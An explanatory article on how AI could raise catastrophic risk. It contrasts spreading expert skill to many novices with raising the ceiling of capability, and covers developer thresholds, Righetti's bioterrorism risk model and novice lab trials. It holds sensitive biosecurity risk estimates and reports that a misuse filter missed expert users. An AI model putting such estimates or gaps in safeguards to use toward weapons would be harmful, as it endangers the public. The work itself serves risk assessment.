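# Breadth of uplift versus ceiling of capability in danger from AI

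## Two routes to danger and the terms used for them

An AI system can make a catastrophe more likely by spreading a dangerous skill that experts already have, or by helping someone do what no expert can. In a hypothetical case of the first kind, a thousand beginners with a basic science education use an AI system that enables each of them to do the work of an ordinary trained specialist. A thousand more people can now do that work, though none of them can do anything that specialists couldn't already do. In a case of the second kind, the beginners get no help, but a single well-funded team uses an AI system to solve a problem that has defeated the best specialists alive. Hardly anyone has gained a skill, but the greatest harm that anyone can cause has increased.

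Researchers mostly discuss these routes in connection with weapons, especially biological ones, and cyberattacks. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI include versions of both routes in their safety rules. The routes also require different evidence. Researchers can learn a lot about the thousand beginners from a trial in which students attempt laboratory work with and without a chatbot, but almost nothing about the team of experts.

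### Uplift, breadth and ceiling

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. If s is how well a person performs a task, uplift is s(with AI) − s(without AI). Because uplift depends on what the person could already do, the same system can give a student a great deal of uplift and a professor none.

*Breadth of uplift* is the number of people who gain a dangerous competence that experts already have. If the task becomes feasible at skill level T, breadth is the number of people whose skill s satisfies s(without AI) < T ≤ s(with AI). Average uplift is therefore a poor guide to breadth. A system could double everyone's skill and still leave them all below T, while a slight improvement could bring thousands who were already close up to T.

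The *ceiling of capability* is the highest performance that anyone, with or without AI, can reach at a task. In the same notation, it is the maximum of s over everybody, so a single person can raise it.

The thousand beginners reach *expert-average competence*, the level of a typical trained specialist rather than the best in the field. The *severity cap* is the greatest harm that can be done with methods human experts already know. As long as a system provides only what experts know, more people may attempt attacks and more of them may succeed, but no single attack exceeds the cap.

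Breadth of uplift refers only to the number of people a system helps. Loose talk of "broad" capability often confuses this with the number of fields in which the system is competent and with how capable it is in any one field. These three quantities can vary independently. A chess program plays far better than any human, but it is competent in only one field. A general-purpose model that a company keeps for ten of its own staff is competent in hundreds of fields but helps only ten people.

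### Language models, design tools and agents

The distinction took shape in biosecurity, where *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) compared how two kinds of AI might help someone misuse biology. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, would mainly lower barriers by explaining, planning and troubleshooting, which puts existing capabilities within reach of more people. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly raise the ceiling of harm for people who are already sophisticated. With neither kind of tool, few actors can cause large-scale harm. The two together raise the ceiling and bring it within reach of more people.

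Even in Sandbrink's account, not all the people whom lower barriers might help were beginners. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons, had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written protocols, but still failed at an important laboratory step. Sandbrink thought that tailored instructions and help with troubleshooting might have let him succeed. People in that position often lack *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people seldom write down or cannot easily put into words. A chatbot can do little for manual skill, but it could supply the small adjustments that practitioners know and do not publish, and combine knowledge from specialists in different fields. The number of fields it covers therefore matters in itself. Secrecy makes large teams hard to run, which held back the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, but a small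 group with passable help in six specialities may not need a large team.

Sandbrink's argument for a higher ceiling relied on the hypothesis that natural pathogens may face evolutionary trade-offs between their properties that a designer could escape. The ceiling also depends on how well a weapon can be controlled. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops, and a state might find more predictable weapons more attractive. Little data supported these arguments. Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative, and the paper cited an exercise in which students without scientific training worked with chatbots for an hour, with no comparison group using only the internet.

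Three years later, it is mostly no longer possible to assign one effect to each kind of tool, because of AI agents, which are language models that can plan, remember, use other software and carry out long tasks by themselves. Specialised biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare the inputs, write scripts, interpret technical outputs and connect several tools into one workflow. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop such models, describes how an agent could take over these tasks. This lowers a barrier for novices, even if the agent does not advance biology. For experts, an agent's ability to coordinate tools may make previously impractical designs feasible, which raises the ceiling. The brief lists tool coordination under both headings. It adds that non-experts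 may in some cases have agents build or adapt new biological tools for narrow tasks.

The brief is preliminary and draws heavily on conversations with experts, but it cites an evaluation by RAND, a research organisation, in which agents managed initial tasks of choosing and operating several biological tools. Commercial products offer similar evidence. OpenAI's biology model of October 2026, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as its general model GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them. Sandbrink partly anticipated this in 2023, writing that language models with further training on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. The type of tool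 is therefore no longer enough to tell which route to danger applies. That also depends on who is using the tool and what that person could have done without it.

### The thresholds

Developers turned the distinction into thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise or recommend stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview labels CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

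Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current text of CB-1 and CB-2. A system reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy them. A system reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind.

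OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, across three areas. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical capabilities carry a real danger of opening "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm" without a close precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

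| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole production of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits with no human involved; or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
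| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Most of the High column concerns breadth. It covers novices, known threats and larger volumes of existing attacks, and OpenAI describes the biological risk at this level as a greater likelihood and frequency of terror events. The entry on self-improvement also fits, since it amounts to giving each researcher one competent professional. The Critical column concerns the ceiling more than breadth, but not consistently. A system that made a regulated biological threat entirely by itself would qualify as Critical, even though regulated threats are already known. Such a system would take breadth to its limit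 by removing the need for a skilled human, without raising the ceiling.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Infobae reported that OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 High for biology and chemistry. The wording of OpenAI's safety rules may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still relied on the April 2025 text.

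Neither company's threshold for novices specifies how many people a model must help, which is odd for a threshold about breadth. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Testing for these would require quite different trials, because a study with a few dozen participants could easily miss an effect confined to one novice in ten thousand.

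The companies define "without AI" by reference to an earlier year, rather than as the present day without the model in question. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic's footnotes suggest a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is useful because, if developers compared each model only with its predecessor, every step might look small even when the total change was large.

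The importance of model theft also differs between the two routes. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for the predecessor of CB-1 need not cover sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog to Anthropic's policy, the danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and the few employees able to steal one hardly affected it. That argument fails for CB-2, where one capable team with one stolen copy may be enough to create the danger. Anthropic therefore recommends that at CB-2 the whole industry protect its models even against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers.

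### The 2026 change to CB-2

The idea behind CB-2 has changed more than once. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for systems that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, widened this to systems that could "significantly help threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It also required the potential damages to be "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

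Version 3.3 replaced that text on 26 May 2026 and compares the model with a human specialist. Anthropic now asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do the whole job, from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number" of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, the "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds, and the weapons must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

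The May text lowered the harm required, from far more than the pandemic caused to about as much, but raised the help required, from significant help to replacing people outright. Whether the threshold as a whole became easier or harder to reach depends on the model. A model that made an excellent team much faster without replacing anyone on it could have met the February text if the weapon was harmful enough, but on a plain reading it does not meet the May text.

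Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that the revision was made "to better track the threat model of concern". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording covers only substitution for scarce expertise and excludes other methods. The objection has some force. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 grants that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. They may not have met the old threshold either, given how much harm it required. An advantage of the new wording is that evaluators can at least try to test whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist, whereas the old phrase "significantly help" is vague enough to fit almost any result.

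The new wording describes a third case, *scarce-expert substitution*, in which AI gives a team the skill of a world-leading specialist whom it could not recruit. On an arbitrary scale, an ordinary specialist might score 60 and the best in the world 90. The thousand beginners go from 20 to 60, while a team that gets a substitute for the scarce expert goes from 60 to 90. This substitution doesn't raise the ceiling, because perhaps a few hundred people were already at 90, and a team would have to pass 90 to raise it.

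A system would not need more than human skill to make the *novel* weapons that CB-2 concerns, though the word "novel" can suggest otherwise. Leading specialists in any science regularly make new things, and a system that only matched them could too. The danger can be serious even if the ceiling of capability stays fixed. Very few people want to cause a catastrophe, as Sandbrink observed, and very few have the highest skill, so there may well be no one in both groups. Scarce-expert substitution could change that by giving the skill to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

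### Systems that only recombine what they have learned

How far a system can get along these routes depends on whether it can exceed the human knowledge it learned from. The limiting case is an *interpolative system*, which can apply and recombine what is in its training data but cannot go beyond it. This is an idealisation that a real system may fit badly, but it is useful as a lower bound on danger, because a system with the same abilities and more could pose any danger that an interpolative system poses.

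An interpolative system's performance depends heavily on *coverage*, the share of the situations and skills needed for a task that the training data already contain. Coverage is different from the number of fields the data include. The data may include something about every branch of a science and still lack the one adjustment that makes an experiment work, because nobody wrote it down. Two features of the task also matter. In a *contested task*, success depends on being better than an opponent who adapts, so an answer that worked before may fail later. Other tasks allow *automatic checking*, which means testing whether an answer works quickly, reliably and with few resources. A system can then try many combinations and keep the few that succeed.

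Beginners need only what ordinary specialists know, and much of that is in print. A few hundred leading experts have greater skill, but little of it may be written down. By definition, no record contains a performance above the human ceiling, although a new combination of recorded parts might amount to one. Which of these levels could an interpolative system help someone reach?

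## How many moderately skilled attackers add up to a large risk

Even the lowest of these levels, the competence of an ordinary specialist, becomes dangerous if enough people reach it and a few of them want to cause a catastrophe. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

N × i × a × p

where N is the number of people who have the system and the necessary money and materials, i is the share of them who want to cause mass harm, a is the share of those who make an attempt that year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. An AI system that brings many people up to expert-average competence raises p for all of them at once. It may also raise i and a, since an attack that looks feasible can tempt people who would otherwise have dismissed the idea.

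If n attackers each have an independent chance q of succeeding, the expected number of successes is nq, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If 1,000 attackers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 such attackers the chance is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is 95%.

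The expected number of attacks is the better guide when each attack kills a few people, because the harm adds up, but when a single attack could kill millions, it matters most whether one happens at all.

### Beginners and experts

A rough calculation shows why beginners might matter more than experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the means. A country of 300 million then has 300 would-be attackers. If 200,000 of its people have doctorates in biology, the same rate gives an average of 0.2 would-be attackers among them, so there is probably none, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. Numbers like these lead to Sandbrink's point that there may be nobody with both the highest skill and the wish to misuse it.

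Since 300 is 1,500 times 0.2, beginners account for more expected successes unless an expert is over 1,500 times likelier to succeed. If experts succeed one time in five, the two groups produce equal expected successes when beginners succeed one time in 7,500. Even if experts always succeeded, beginners would be the greater danger if their own chance of success were above one in 1,500. Chances this small are very hard to measure. A trial of 300 beginners, each with a one in 7,500 chance, would produce no successes 96% of the time.

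The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes people in both groups are equally likely to intend harm. It also ignores whether an untrained person could get the materials, stay hidden and keep going for months.

### If almost anyone could do it

In the extreme case, p is close to one for nearly everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a world in the "easy nukes" thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

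Secrecy would not have lasted long. To persuade colleagues not to publish, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea, and scientists elsewhere would have found it for themselves. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but Bostrom thinks many cities would still have been destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

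Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and he assumes that any large population contains some. In the formula, this means i is small but never zero, so attacks occur once N is large and p is near one. Bostrom calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no dependable global governance exists, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now.

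Under this definition, the easier an attack is, the less destructive each one needs to be. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people. Reaching that figure would take 120,000 successful attacks if each killed 10,000 people, but only two if each killed a billion. Breadth alone therefore reaches Bostrom's threshold only if each attack can already do enormous harm, which depends on the severity cap.

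Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson replied sceptically in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that many people in technology say small groups are becoming able to do more damage, with germs, bombs or computer hacking, but that nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend. He also worried that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy. His first objection is a good one against claims that the danger has been growing for decades. It has less force against Bostrom's argument, which concerns a technology that nobody has invented yet and that would not show up in past data.

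Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models how long civilisations like ours survive. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), where E is the number of people, groups or states that have a means of ending civilisation and can deliver it, and P is the chance per year that each one sets it off, whether from hatred, folly or accident. The expected wait for the end is about 1/(E × P) years. If P is 0.00001, the expected wait is 100 years with a thousand such actors and one year with a hundred thousand.

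Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about two for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, Sotos found about 180,000 names that each appeared on five or more papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. If all of these people could end civilisation, each one's chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 26 million per year for civilisation to have even a 50% chance of lasting a century.

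No known technique gives those authors that power, so Sotos assumes one that someone has "yet to describe". Sotos also assumes that the weapon never fails, that E and P stay constant, and that everyone acts independently. The most doubtful assumption here is that P stays fixed while E grows a hundredfold. The first thousand people with a dangerous skill learned it through years of training, often inside institutions that supervise them. The next 99,000 may be quite different, and might be more or less dangerous per person. Sotos does consider one bad case, in which somebody learns the skill specifically to use it. P is then 1 for that person, and the expected wait before an attack is practically zero.

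### An estimate for epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the AI policy non-profit GovAI, presents a more detailed model. It estimates the chance that a "lone wolf" causes an epidemic with a known virus. A lone wolf here means one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or state, and an epidemic means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people.

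The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make the virus in a lab, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the lab, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti then compares the present with a hypothetical AI system that meets two conditions. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the lab work within three months. It also helps them write plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The comparison leaves out any safeguards a developer might add.

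| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% with AI | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.05%, rising to 1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
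| Expected releases per year (product of the rows above) | 0.006, rising to 0.012 | 0.002, rising to 0.034 | 0.0003, rising to 0.010 |

The first four rows are Righetti's central estimates. Multiplying them gives about one release every 130 years without the AI system and one every 18 years with it. About a fifth of releases would become epidemics, which puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.15% without the system and about 1% with it. Righetti estimates an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Simulations that vary the factors within their ranges give an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year without the system and 14,000 with it, a little over half of what multiplying the central figures would give. The additional 12,000 deaths a year would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

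The table partly reverses the conclusion of the rough calculation. If the rates of trying apply across each whole group, about 2.6 people a year try today. Only about one in 60 of them has a biology doctorate, but these few account for around three quarters of the expected releases. Biology PhDs are 20 times likelier than other graduates to succeed in the laboratory, 2.5 times likelier to manage the rest, and ten times likelier to try. Each is therefore 500 times as dangerous as another graduate, while the other graduates are only about 133 times as numerous. With the AI system, people without a biology doctorate account for almost four fifths of the expected releases. On these estimates, most of the added danger would come from beginners, though they are not the main danger now.

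Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the system and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a similar increase from a slightly lower start. Their having read Righetti's reasoning and numbers first makes this weaker support. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

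Righetti then modelled a system that also helps find a virus likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The number of people able to make a virus stays the same, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%. But raising the ceiling of capability in this way nearly quadruples expected deaths in the model, from 14,000 a year to about 52,000, mostly because the epidemics would be worse.

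### Are skilled people likelier to try?

This comparison depends heavily on the tenfold difference in the rate of trying. If biology PhDs were no likelier to try than other graduates, those graduates would already account for almost three times as many expected releases as PhDs. Which group poses the greater danger today therefore depends largely on how closely intent correlates with skill, and there is very little data on that.

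Righetti gives two reasons to expect more capable people to try more often. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and people are more willing to spend months on a project they have a fair chance of finishing. The second reason applies to anyone who gets help from AI, so the model doubles the rate of trying among non-experts when their odds improve. The effects of a higher success rate and a higher rate of trying also multiply. Raising only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of trying to one in a million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

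The two best-known cases both involved trained people. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States, and five people died. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. If they were right, he was the kind of expert with intent that the rough calculation makes improbable. Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist, as Sandbrink noted, and plenty of money. According to Righetti, it spent around $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but after several failures with biological agents it switched to a chemical weapon. Aum had strong intent and made a large effort, but p, its chance of success with biological agents, was still too low.

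Two cases cannot establish how common intent is among experts. They are also a biased sample, because a beginner who wanted to do the same but found it hopeless would probably have left no trace. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists thought more than ten people a year had wanted to use it. If they are right, the public record understates intent by a factor of 30 or more.

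Most people who do try would also give up early. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey of forecasters that, of the would-be attackers who put in one month of work, about a third would last three months and only 8% would last a year. According to the survey, a graduate's chance of success is below 1% after three months and about 7% after a year, so almost two thirds of graduates' expected successes come from the few who continue for at least a year. To make a large difference, an AI system would have to help those who give up early by getting a beginner through the laboratory work in three to six months, because help that takes effect only after a year of practice would reach hardly anyone. An attacker who is losing patience can also usually turn to explosives instead.

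### Copycats, arrests and defences

The formula 1 − (1 − q)^n assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, but real attackers influence one another. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that half of them were carried out by individuals who were inspired by a group but had no links to one. One well-publicised, successful biological attack might set off a similar wave. However, the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

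Attackers who use the same methods can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a method has an even chance of being useless, and that if it works, each of 1,000 attackers has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 43%. If the method works, the expected number is two. Shared uncertainty of this kind raises both the chance that no attack succeeds and the chance that several do.

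In the epidemic model, Righetti's estimate that a fifth of releases take off includes a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could start an epidemic. The surveyed experts split into two camps on this question. If no known design could, every attacker using one would fail. On that estimate, the chance of an epidemic therefore cannot go above 40% without a new design, however many people gain the skill.

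More attackers give the police more chances to notice something. Righetti cites three studies of lone terrorists, in which between a fifth and three quarters of them told someone about their plans or let something slip. If a quarter of attempts ended in arrest and one in a thousand succeeded, the police would make 250 arrests on average before the first success, which would be an unmistakable warning. If AI raised the success rate to one in ten and nothing else changed, they would make only two or three. Uplift can therefore reduce the warning before a successful attack, a harm that the expected number of attacks does not measure.

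People who work alone are also harder to catch. In one study that Righetti cites, an average of 1,900 days passed between a lone terrorist's first preparations and arrest, compared with 370 for members of groups. The comparison is imperfect, since some of the lone terrorists may have done very little in those years. Still, if AI lets one person do what used to take a team, it probably removes some of the leaks that expose teams.

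Defences would improve too. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count Righetti cites, and almost all involved agents that do not spread from person to person. For such attacks to kill a thousand people a year, about ten a year would each have to kill a hundred. Righetti doubts this would happen, because society would respond after the first few. Sotos allows for the same effect by letting better defences reduce E, the number of people whose weapon would still work.

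This is a strong reason to expect that the harm from many small attacks would not simply keep adding up. The reason is weaker when a single attack can start an epidemic, because the learning would begin only after the first success, and the average epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people. Defences against such attacks therefore have to be in place beforehand.

### The September 2026 cases

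AI companies can sometimes see attempts while they are under way. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several users whose work with its Claude models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, described the wider set of misuse cases in the company's report as efforts by "bad actors". But CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* pointed out that the people in all five biological cases were working scientists and that Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm.

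Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research on viruses and toxins that could have been used for medicine or weapons. Some of it had links to military or state programmes. The company also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic banned the accounts, but one operator returned within days.

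None of these cases fits the breadth route, because the users were already specialists. Several worked in institutions with state support, which puts them outside Righetti's model as well. In one case, Anthropic judged that its weaker models had given mostly clerical help. In another, a user had a newer model draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Two of the projects went ahead largely unhindered by Anthropic's automatic filter, which shows that a safeguard built for one route can be nearly irrelevant to the other. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these users were experts working on new compounds.

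The cases also show how hard it is to observe i, even with the whole conversation on record. Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to err on the side of caution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. When intent is rare, such caution mostly affects innocent users. If one user in a million means harm, a filter that wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand will flag about a thousand innocent people for every user who does. Many of them would be biologists, since they ask questions that look dangerous. The September cases are therefore useful evidence of who wants access to these models, but very weak evidence of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

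Cybercrime is a useful contrast because many people already intend to commit it. When thousands are already trying, a rise in p leads to more successful attacks almost at once. Anthropic studied cyber misuse by 832 accounts it had banned in the year to March 2026 and concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk users from high-risk ones. Its September report describes a lone activist and individual criminals running campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. These are case studies rather than the data series Hanson asked for, but they are evidence of the kind of change he doubted.

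In biology, the same rise in p could go unnoticed for years because so few people attempt attacks. Righetti expects intent to remain the hardest factor to estimate, at least without access to secret intelligence. Beginners' success rate is easier to study because researchers can give volunteers a harmless version of the laboratory work and count how many finish it.

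## Whether AI gives beginners the competence of an average expert

The largest trial of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

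Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no training except in safety. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Their five tasks used harmless materials to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

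Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also published the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
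| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

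The researchers also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of AI helping at all is 85.5%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they planned, though it uses much more of the data. Mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little, but they clearly didn't turn most beginners into specialists.

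Most forecasters had expected more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of beginners would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated beginners the most, even without AI. They forecast 40% and 30%, while superforecasters forecast 16% and 8%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

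*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein from it, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished, and a chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three with AI and two without.

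These results could reflect a real benefit from AI or chance. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would still fall in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what a beginner could do without that help.

### Written and computer-based tasks

Beginners gain much more from AI when they only have to answer questions or write code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task,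 with or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for beginners with AI as for those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI averaged 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, they scored 25% and the experts scored 33%.

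By this measure, AI did give beginners the competence of an average expert, but the measure is narrow. On most of these tests, people score only if they pick every correct statement, and no wrong ones, from a list of four to ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague. An expert who scores 22% under those conditions can still run an experiment, because in the laboratory they can try something, see that it failed and recognise why, whereas a beginner who scores 28% with a chatbot may be unable to do any of that.

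The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, so a beginner who had copied its answers would have nearly doubled their score. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which beginners with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so the beginners' score may be inflated.

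AI also failed to help on one long virology task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key research paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from help finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak because the task instructions participants received were missing a section.

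Earlier written trials had found much less benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, non-significant benefit, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. Better models probably explain some of the difference between these results and Zhang's, but the tasks and participants differed too, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing estimates from such different kinds of study.

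In a recent trial, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a complete protocol for recovering a known virus. Those who used Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, significantly fewer than a group with only the internet. The trial mainly measures what AI adds to existing training, rather than how much it helps beginners.

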